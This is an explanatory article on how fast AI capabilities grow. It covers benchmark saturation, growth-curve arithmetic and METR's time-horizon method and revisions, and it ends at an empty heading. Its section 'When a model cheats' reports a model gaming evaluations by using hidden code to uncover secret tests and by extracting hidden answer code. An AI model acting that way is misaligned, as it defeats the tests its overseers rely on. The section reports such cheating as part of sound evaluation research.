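# How Fast AI Capabilities Are Growing: The Measurements, the Trends and the Case For and Against Extrapolating Them

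## What is being measured, and what exponential growth means

Generative AI models are computer programs trained on very large collections of examples to produce text, software, images or other material. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI released in 2019, could barely get through a coherent paragraph. Six years later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the rival company Anthropic, wrote complex programs in a single attempt. The newsletter Second Thoughts drew this contrast in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. It is harder to establish how fast such models improve, and whether the pace will hold, than to show that they have improved. But anyone planning for the models of two or three years from now has to assume some answer.

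Researchers and commentators hold four views on how AI capabilities are growing. Some think they grow at a steady exponential rate because the computing power and research effort behind them do. Others think growth is speeding up because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Sceptics of extrapolation expect growth to slow as money, data or ideas run short. A fourth group accepts the measured growth but thinks it is limited to tasks that are easy to test, which may be a poor guide to most paid work.

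### Why test scores give no growth rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. The frontier is the best result any model had reached by a given date. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. Two recent benchmarks saturated faster than that.

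FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Mathematicians write the problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer marks it. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers drew from their own short research projects. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, which would be three of the 48 private problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, a record that Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had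 solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different versions of the test. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in November 2025 in the token budget, the cap on how much text a model may read and write during one attempt. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving the 43 described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In at least one earlier case, a faulty grader had marked correct answers from several models as wrong, so some of the later rise probably reflects a better test rather than better models.

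Another concern is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, though the number of problems is small. These concerns do not account for a rise of more than 90 points in 14 months.

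The top score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, rose from below 1% to over 60% in less than half a year. The benchmark consists of small games on a coloured grid, without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed when they first played the game. At the launch in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. The best verified result was then 0.51%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

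Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier results, because it comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and works the same way for every developer. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Astra's two scores on the same games are 37 points apart, a larger gap than many of the advances that developers announce.

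A score capped at 100% has to flatten eventually, whatever happens to the ability behind it. The like-for-like scores rose from 0.51% to 62.7% in little more than five months, a factor of about 123. That is nearly seven doublings, or one about every three weeks, and at that pace the score would have passed 100% before the end of September 2026.

The steep part of the score's rise is no better as a measure, because it depends on how the designers spread the difficulty of the tasks. If most tasks are about equally hard, a modest improvement lets a model solve nearly all of them, but if difficulty varies widely, the same improvement raises the score only a little. Scores at the bottom of the scale are equally uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0% on Tier 4 in July 2025, so nobody could have ranked them by that score.

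A harder test shows differences between models again, but it starts a new scale. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved and asked for proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, scored 3%. The two scores cannot be joined into one trend line, and as Second Thoughts pointed out, the history of AI testing consists largely of such breaks. Another came in late November 2026, when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, compared the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of 206 tasks that they had released that same month. These models had almost nothing left to gain on Tier 4, because GPT-6 Astra had already solved 40 of the 41 private problems and they could improve on that by only one.

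### The arithmetic of doubling

A growth rate needs a quantity without a ceiling. The one at the centre of this debate is the time horizon, an estimate by the research organisation METR of how long a task, in skilled human time, a model can complete half the time. Let H(t) be such a quantity at time t, H₀ its starting value and d its doubling time. Exponential growth then means

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

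A quantity that doubles every d days quadruples in 2d days and grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. A doubling time of 207 days gives a yearly growth factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 2^3.33, or about 10. After three years, the quantity has grown by a factor of 39 at the slower rate and 1,024 at the faster one.

A yearly growth factor g can also be converted to a doubling time of 365/log₂(g) days. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that training compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, which means it has doubled about every six months.

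When a quantity is the product of several factors, its annual growth is the product of theirs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware rises 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call the growth of effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Tenfold growth a year is again a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They acknowledge that the figure is uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the algorithmic gain at sixfold, which alone would raise the product to 22.5 and shorten the doubling time to about 81 days.

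### Three curves that start out alike

What defines exponential growth is a constant percentage rate. Under logistic growth the rate falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling K:

H(t) = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The growth rate is the unrestricted rate multiplied by (1 − H/K). When H is a thousandth of the ceiling K, growth is at 99.9% of the unrestricted rate, and when H reaches half of K, it is at 50%.

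Growth can also be faster than exponential, with doubling times that shrink. The best-known case is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises with the quantity itself:

H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/T)^a

Here each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, the parameter a sets that fraction, and the quantity becomes infinite at the finite time T. Such a curve could arise if better AI systems sped up the research that produces still better ones. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a possibility but add that in finite systems frictions normally slow growth long before T, making the whole curve S-shaped. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite time. For example, a quantity that follows 2^(t²) has ever shorter doubling times but is finite at every date.

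In the table, all three curves start at 1 and time is in units of the first doubling time, d. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. Each doubling on the hyperbolic curve takes 10% less time than the last.

| Time elapsed | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2d | 4 | 3.99 | 4.3 |
| 4d | 16 | 15.8 | 29 |
| 6d | 64 | 60 | 415 |
| 8d | 256 | 204 | 39,700 |
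| 10d | 1,024 | 506 | infinite |
| 12d | 4,096 | 804 | – |

After six doublings, the logistic curve is only 6% below the exponential. With a doubling time of 207 days, six doublings take 3.4 years, and a measurement error of more than a few per cent would hide the difference. The slowdown becomes obvious only near half the ceiling, and nobody knows the ceiling in advance. A long, regular exponential record is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling, and analysts can fit a logistic curve to METR's data for the same reason.

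Hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, diverges from a steady exponential sooner, but it can look like an exponential whose doubling time shortened once and then stayed constant. Either could put a run of recent results above the old trend line. Results from a handful of new AI models will be consistent with both, though the two imply very different values a few years out.

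### Exponential in what?

Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the units. If five models released at equal intervals can handle tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, their progress is exponential when measured in minutes but linear when measured in doublings (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). Both descriptions are correct, so calling progress "linear" or "exponential" means little unless the units are given.

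The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, on a scale where steady progress appears as a straight line. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Ratios of ECI scores have no meaning, so these figures don't show that Astra is 1.2% more capable. Scores also vary by subject. Astra scores 170 when only mathematics is counted and 164 when only software engineering is counted, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

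Percentages can also be converted to an open-ended scale, such as odds, the number of successes for each failure. Odds are useful for mid-range scores but unreliable near the top of a test. On a 41-problem test, 40 correct answers give odds of 40 to 1 and 39 give 19.5 to 1, so one more mistake roughly halves the result, and a perfect score has no finite odds. Changing the scale also can't recover information that a saturated test didn't capture.

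A more consequential mistake is to confuse the inputs to AI with its capabilities. Effective compute may grow tenfold a year while capabilities follow a different trend. Genewein and colleagues explain that if each further step in ability requires a multiple of the previous effort, exponential inputs produce only linear progress, whereas if ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. They regard anything in between as possible. Price is a separate measure, and the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year by one estimate they cite and 13 a year by another. Training compute, effective compute and price have all changed exponentially in recent years, but at different rates, and none of these is the growth rate of AI as a whole.

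### What a trend forecast assumes

Forecasters who extrapolate begin by fitting a line. On a logarithmic scale the exponential formula becomes

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

which is a straight line with slope 1/d, and fitting it to the frontier results gives an estimate of d. Because the results scatter around the line, the estimate has a margin of error, and the damage from that margin grows with distance. Suppose the data allow any doubling time between 180 and 240 days. Half a year ahead, the forecast growth lies between 1.7-fold and twofold, which is precise enough for most purposes. Three years ahead it lies between 24-fold and 68-fold. Genewein and colleagues warn that with exponential or hyperbolic growth the margins widen so quickly that the central forecast may be of little use for decisions.

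That margin covers only the scatter around the line. It does not cover the chance that the causes of the trend will stop or that new ones will add to it, so the forecaster has to make an assumption about them. If spending on hardware, for example, kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would be more than 9,500 times its present level in a decade. That growth must slow at some point, and the past data do not show when. The link from compute to performance may not hold either. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate the two, have predicted well over limited ranges but have failed in some cases.

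Extrapolation is still better than guesswork when the causes of a trend can be identified. Sarma and colleagues think trends in compute and investment are useful for prediction, because compute trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors have their own money at stake. They are less confident in forecasts based on these trends, because few of those forecasts have reached their target dates and there is little record to calibrate them against.

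## How METR turns task lengths into a growth rate

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. This puts a three-second multiple-choice question and an eight-hour programming project on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method and applied it to six years of models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3.

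### The tasks and the human times

The researchers combined 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps from a developer's day that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a benchmark covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. For example, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. The remaining seven are the research engineering problems of RE-Bench, such as making a training program run faster, and each is allotted eight hours. Software scores the answers to all 170 tasks.

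METR wrote the SWAA tasks because its first trend line covered too short a period. GPT-3 scores zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, so with those tasks alone the team could only measure models from 2023 onwards. Those models gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave about three, and the team did not trust either figure for a forecast. The SWAA tasks are very short, which let the team include GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR wrote them without seeing how any model performed on them.

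The human times come from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for success and speed. The human baseline for an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits times that differ by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The team estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable attempts. RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours by design, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

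These times have errors in both directions. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the times leave out the failures. The people who would have taken longest were the most likely to give up, so the baselines for long tasks are probably too short. Kwa and colleagues still excluded failures because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, including a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to abandon a hard task early.

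The professionals METR hired were new to the code they worked on. When METR gave them problems from one of its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took them 81 minutes and a maintainer five. The models' success rates matched what the newcomers' times would predict, not what the maintainers' times would. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

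### From success rates to a horizon

To attempt a task, a model needs a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and shows it the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and turned every result into a success or a failure, using human performance as the threshold where a task allowed partial scores. They then fitted a curve for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

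P is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes people time t, and h and b are the values that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of only 1/√n, because a model that solves one crossword task, for example, tends to solve the others.

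The formula is a variant of item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. An exam board uses candidates' answers to estimate their abilities and the questions' difficulties together. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and estimates only the model's ability.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a convenient example. On METR's original suite it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so at t = 27 the formula requires

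b × (ln 289 − ln 27) = ln 4

and b is 1.386/2.371, or about 0.58. The whole curve follows from these two numbers. It predicts a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

With this value of b, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. This slope is gentle enough that on tasks of about 19 hours, four times the model's horizon, the predicted success rate is still 31%. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds, but that figure should not be treated as a measurement. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

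The choice of a 50% success rate affects the measured task length, or horizon, more than its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but the two doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. For Opus 4.5 the gap was almost elevenfold, with a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon about the same as those of older models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) is based on the idea that an agent has a constant risk of failure in each minute of work. That would make the gap about threefold for every model. The measured gaps are larger, so success rates fall more gradually with task length than they would under a constant risk.

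Some of the variation between models is probably noise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares METR's method with a version that gives all models the same b. The shared-b version better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, according to 11 of 12 measures. With a shared b, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so a model that sets a record at 50% also sets one at 80%.

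A model with a 50% success rate may have a much higher or lower chance on any given task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help only on the tasks with mixed results.

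### Does human time predict difficulty?

The method depends on longer tasks being harder for models as well as for people. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all models. The critique *How to game the METR plot* objects that this straight-line relationship looks good only for the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute. Kwa and colleagues had themselves noted a jump in success rates between those tasks and the longer HCAST ones.

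Nguyen and Fithian used a later, larger suite of 228 tasks, with results from 26 models, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted held-out results better, and it moved some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes outside METR's published intervals.

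This casts more doubt on reading horizons as literal minutes than on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it to time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's series seems to track a real ability even where the conversion to minutes is poor.

### From horizons to a doubling time

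In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which gave a doubling time of 207 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an increase of about 3,300 times, or nearly 12 doublings. The line explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. Linear growth in minutes and a hyperbolic curve both fitted badly.

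The team estimated the margin of error with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. They drew task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recalculated every horizon and the doubling time from the new set. After 10,000 rounds of this, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days.

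The interval for a single model's time horizon is far wider than the interval for the growth rate. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, it ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The growth rate is more certain because the errors in the horizon estimates are shared across models. A sample with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon, which moves the trend line down but barely changes its slope.

Proportional errors in the human times have the same effect. If every task really took a tenth of its assigned time, the whole line would shift by 3.3 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, forecasts would come true less than two years late. An error in the growth rate matters more. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon. Getting from there to one working month, or 167 hours, would take eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving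 o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

Errors that differ between short and long tasks do change the slope of the trend line, as a second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, showed. It consists of real bugs from public software projects, with estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need to fix them. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They attributed part of the difference to the time estimates. METR's contractors spent an average of 33 minutes on four of the easiest fixes, while the estimates implied about four minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks makes early models look weaker than they were, and later progress look faster.

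### The revision of January 2026

By the end of 2025 the original suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

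METR measured 14 models again. The table gives the frontier results it listed for both suites, in minutes, with the intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
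| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Nearly all the new values lie within the old intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, which makes the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on TH1.1, though the models themselves had not changed. The switch in software from Vivaria to Inspect explains little of this. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. METR attributes the change to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks.

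Adding long tasks also narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are too high on average, recent horizons are too high and growth looks faster than it was, and the reverse is true if they are too low. The bootstrap cannot detect such an error because every resample uses the same estimates.

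The table shows the values METR published in January. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the figures on its website have since changed.

### How the starting year changes the forecast

METR's January release gives three doubling times for the same series. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days since 2024. The rate since 2019 uses the old results for the three models before GPT-4. The next table extends each rate from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, and the last column gives the month when the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours.

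| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | One working month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours | February 2027 |

After one year, the fastest forecast is almost five times the slowest. Scatter in the points explains little of this gap, because the interval for the rate since 2023 excludes the rates from the other two starting years.

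Part of the difference comes from 2023, when the two versions of GPT-4 appeared eight months apart with practically the same horizon on TH1.1. A trend that starts in 2023 therefore begins with a flat stretch that a trend starting in 2024 leaves out.

Fitting the trend to a long period uses more models and makes it harder to manipulate the result to suit a preferred conclusion, but it averages over changes in how developers built models. A short period reflects current methods but provides few results. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and early 2025 and said they had little confidence in the trend for that period. Using the full record, their central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. Using the recent trend, the probability of reaching it by the end of 2027 was 50%. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope if growth stayed above the long-term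 trend.

The better reason for choosing a starting year is a belief about what changed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing many-step tasks. They think this will more likely than not speed up the trend, but allow that it might be a one-time boost from the easiest gains. *METR time horizons now 10x year* adopts the faster rate after the January revision but still predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending.

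The usual margins of error take the starting year as given, so they don't show how much the growth rate depends on it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, extends the trends since 2019 and since 2023 side by side, and resamples the models 10,000 times. Its margins show how much the result depends on which models are in the fit, but not on which tasks, while METR's main interval covers the choice of tasks but not of models.

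While Opus 4.5 still held the record, a METR researcher noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which agrees with the first row of the table. About a month later, the same researcher considered those forecasts much too conservative for software engineering (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure.

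### Common misreadings

A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. A model could also run for days without finishing a task that takes a person an hour.

Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time. The long tasks METR has in mind are those in which each step depends on the last, such as repairing a complicated system where every fix exposes another fault.

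The horizon applies to a particular set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and critics doubt how much of ordinary work resembles them. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do half of all jobs, or half of what an employee does in a day. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the task lengths reflect how long a newcomer to the code takes, and an employee who knows the code may finish an eight-hour task in a few hours.

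## What happened when models outgrew the tests

Within weeks of releasing its expanded suite, TH1.1, METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated" in its February progress report and said that measuring stronger models would require still longer tasks. Over the next few months, the best models exceeded the longest time horizon TH1.1 could measure, and their published horizons came to depend on a handful of tasks and on how METR scored them.

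### Why the upper limit disappears

METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate a model's horizon. It fits the curve that makes the model's actual results most likely. Failures on long tasks keep the estimate down, because a model with a very long horizon would rarely fail them. If a model solves every task, each increase in the horizon makes the results slightly more likely, so the best-fitting value is infinite. If the model fails a few tasks, the estimate is finite but depends heavily on those few.

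Suppose a suite has five tasks that take people about 20 hours each, and that doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success. A model that solves three of the five succeeds 60% of the time, but with so few tasks the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. On METR's curve, that range corresponds to a horizon of 3.4 to 360 hours. If the model solves all five, the horizon's lower limit is about 18 hours and there is no upper limit.

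Results on shorter tasks raise the lower end of this range but do little to limit the upper end, so the interval stretches upward when a model nears the test's ceiling. A model that solves nearly every task of four to eight hours is unlikely to have a horizon of 3.4 hours. But those results barely help distinguish a horizon of 40 hours from one of 360, because a model with either horizon would solve most of these tasks.

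Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite, so METR had little with which to set an upper bound on its 50% horizon. METR estimated the horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with an estimate half as long. The two estimates imply that the horizon doubled in two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that, even if GPT-5.2's six hours were exact, the true change could be anything from a slight decline to a doubling every two and a half weeks. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

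The next record had no usable central estimate. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. A lower bound can't be plotted as an ordinary point on a trend line, because growth after Opus 4.6 would look slow if Mythos Preview were placed at exactly 16 hours and explosive if it were placed at 60 hours. The test results could not show which was closer.

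The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that observers made too much of this. He says Mythos Preview exhausted the suite only at the 50% success level, which he considers a low bar, and that the suite can still measure plenty of further progress at 80%. He is right about the 80% level, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, and TH1.1 has many tasks both shorter and longer than that.

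But the 80% series only postpones the problem. Going from four hours to 16 hours takes two doublings, or about seven months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faulty tasks also distort the 80% series more. If a scoring error made one long task in five impossible to pass, even a perfect model would pass only 80% of the long tasks.

### Long tasks with estimated times

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get a valid human time for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, and uses an expert's estimate instead. These include 26 of the 31 long tasks but only about one in five of the others. The newest models' horizons depend most on the long tasks, so they rely heavily on these less certain estimates.

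Measuring more long tasks is difficult partly because it takes so many hours of skilled work. About four people typically attempt each task, so a 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of professional work. The 2,529 hours that people spent on all the tasks in METR's original study would cover only 15 tasks of that length.

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time, which widened the horizon intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which fits the earlier point that the slowest people tend to drop out of the averages. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a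 factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all the code behind these results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the contrast is consistent with METR's own finding that errors shared by all models shift the trend line without changing its slope much.

ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope of METR's trend and that only METR has the data to test. If so, the times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's chart shows.

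### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its curves. Regularization is a penalty that discourages extreme values in a statistical fit. When data are scarce, it can keep an estimate from growing without limit. But the less the results constrain a model's horizon, the more the estimate depends on the size of the penalty.

The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In a note on modelling choices later that month, METR (2026) gave the correction as an example of how results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as the suite saturates.

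A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of growth at 3.6 months per doubling. It hardly affects a long trend. METR's January table shows about 6.5 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so removing a third of a doubling from the end would lengthen the average doubling time by about 5%.

The same correction can remove much of the growth measured over a few months. In the January table, the horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 320 for Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5's horizon were cut by the full 20% and GPT-5's were left unchanged, Opus 4.5's would be 256 minutes, and more than half of the growth between the two, counted in doublings, would disappear. Any apparent acceleration in the last two or three points of the chart is based on differences of about this size.

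### When a model cheats

Some models pass a test without doing the task. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

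METR had been trying to close such loopholes for some time. When it built TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by cheating (METR, January 2026). It now gives a model six independent attempts at each task. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people review these before METR decides the score.

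The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this check. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

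No rule for scoring cheating attempts fully solves the problem. Counting them all as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with skills it may not have. Dropping them probably skews the results too, because a model may cheat most often on the tasks it finds hardest, which would leave a sample that is too easy.

METR believes that the prompts in its testing software can influence how often a model cheats, so different prompts might have produced a different horizon. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

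### The new suite of November 2026

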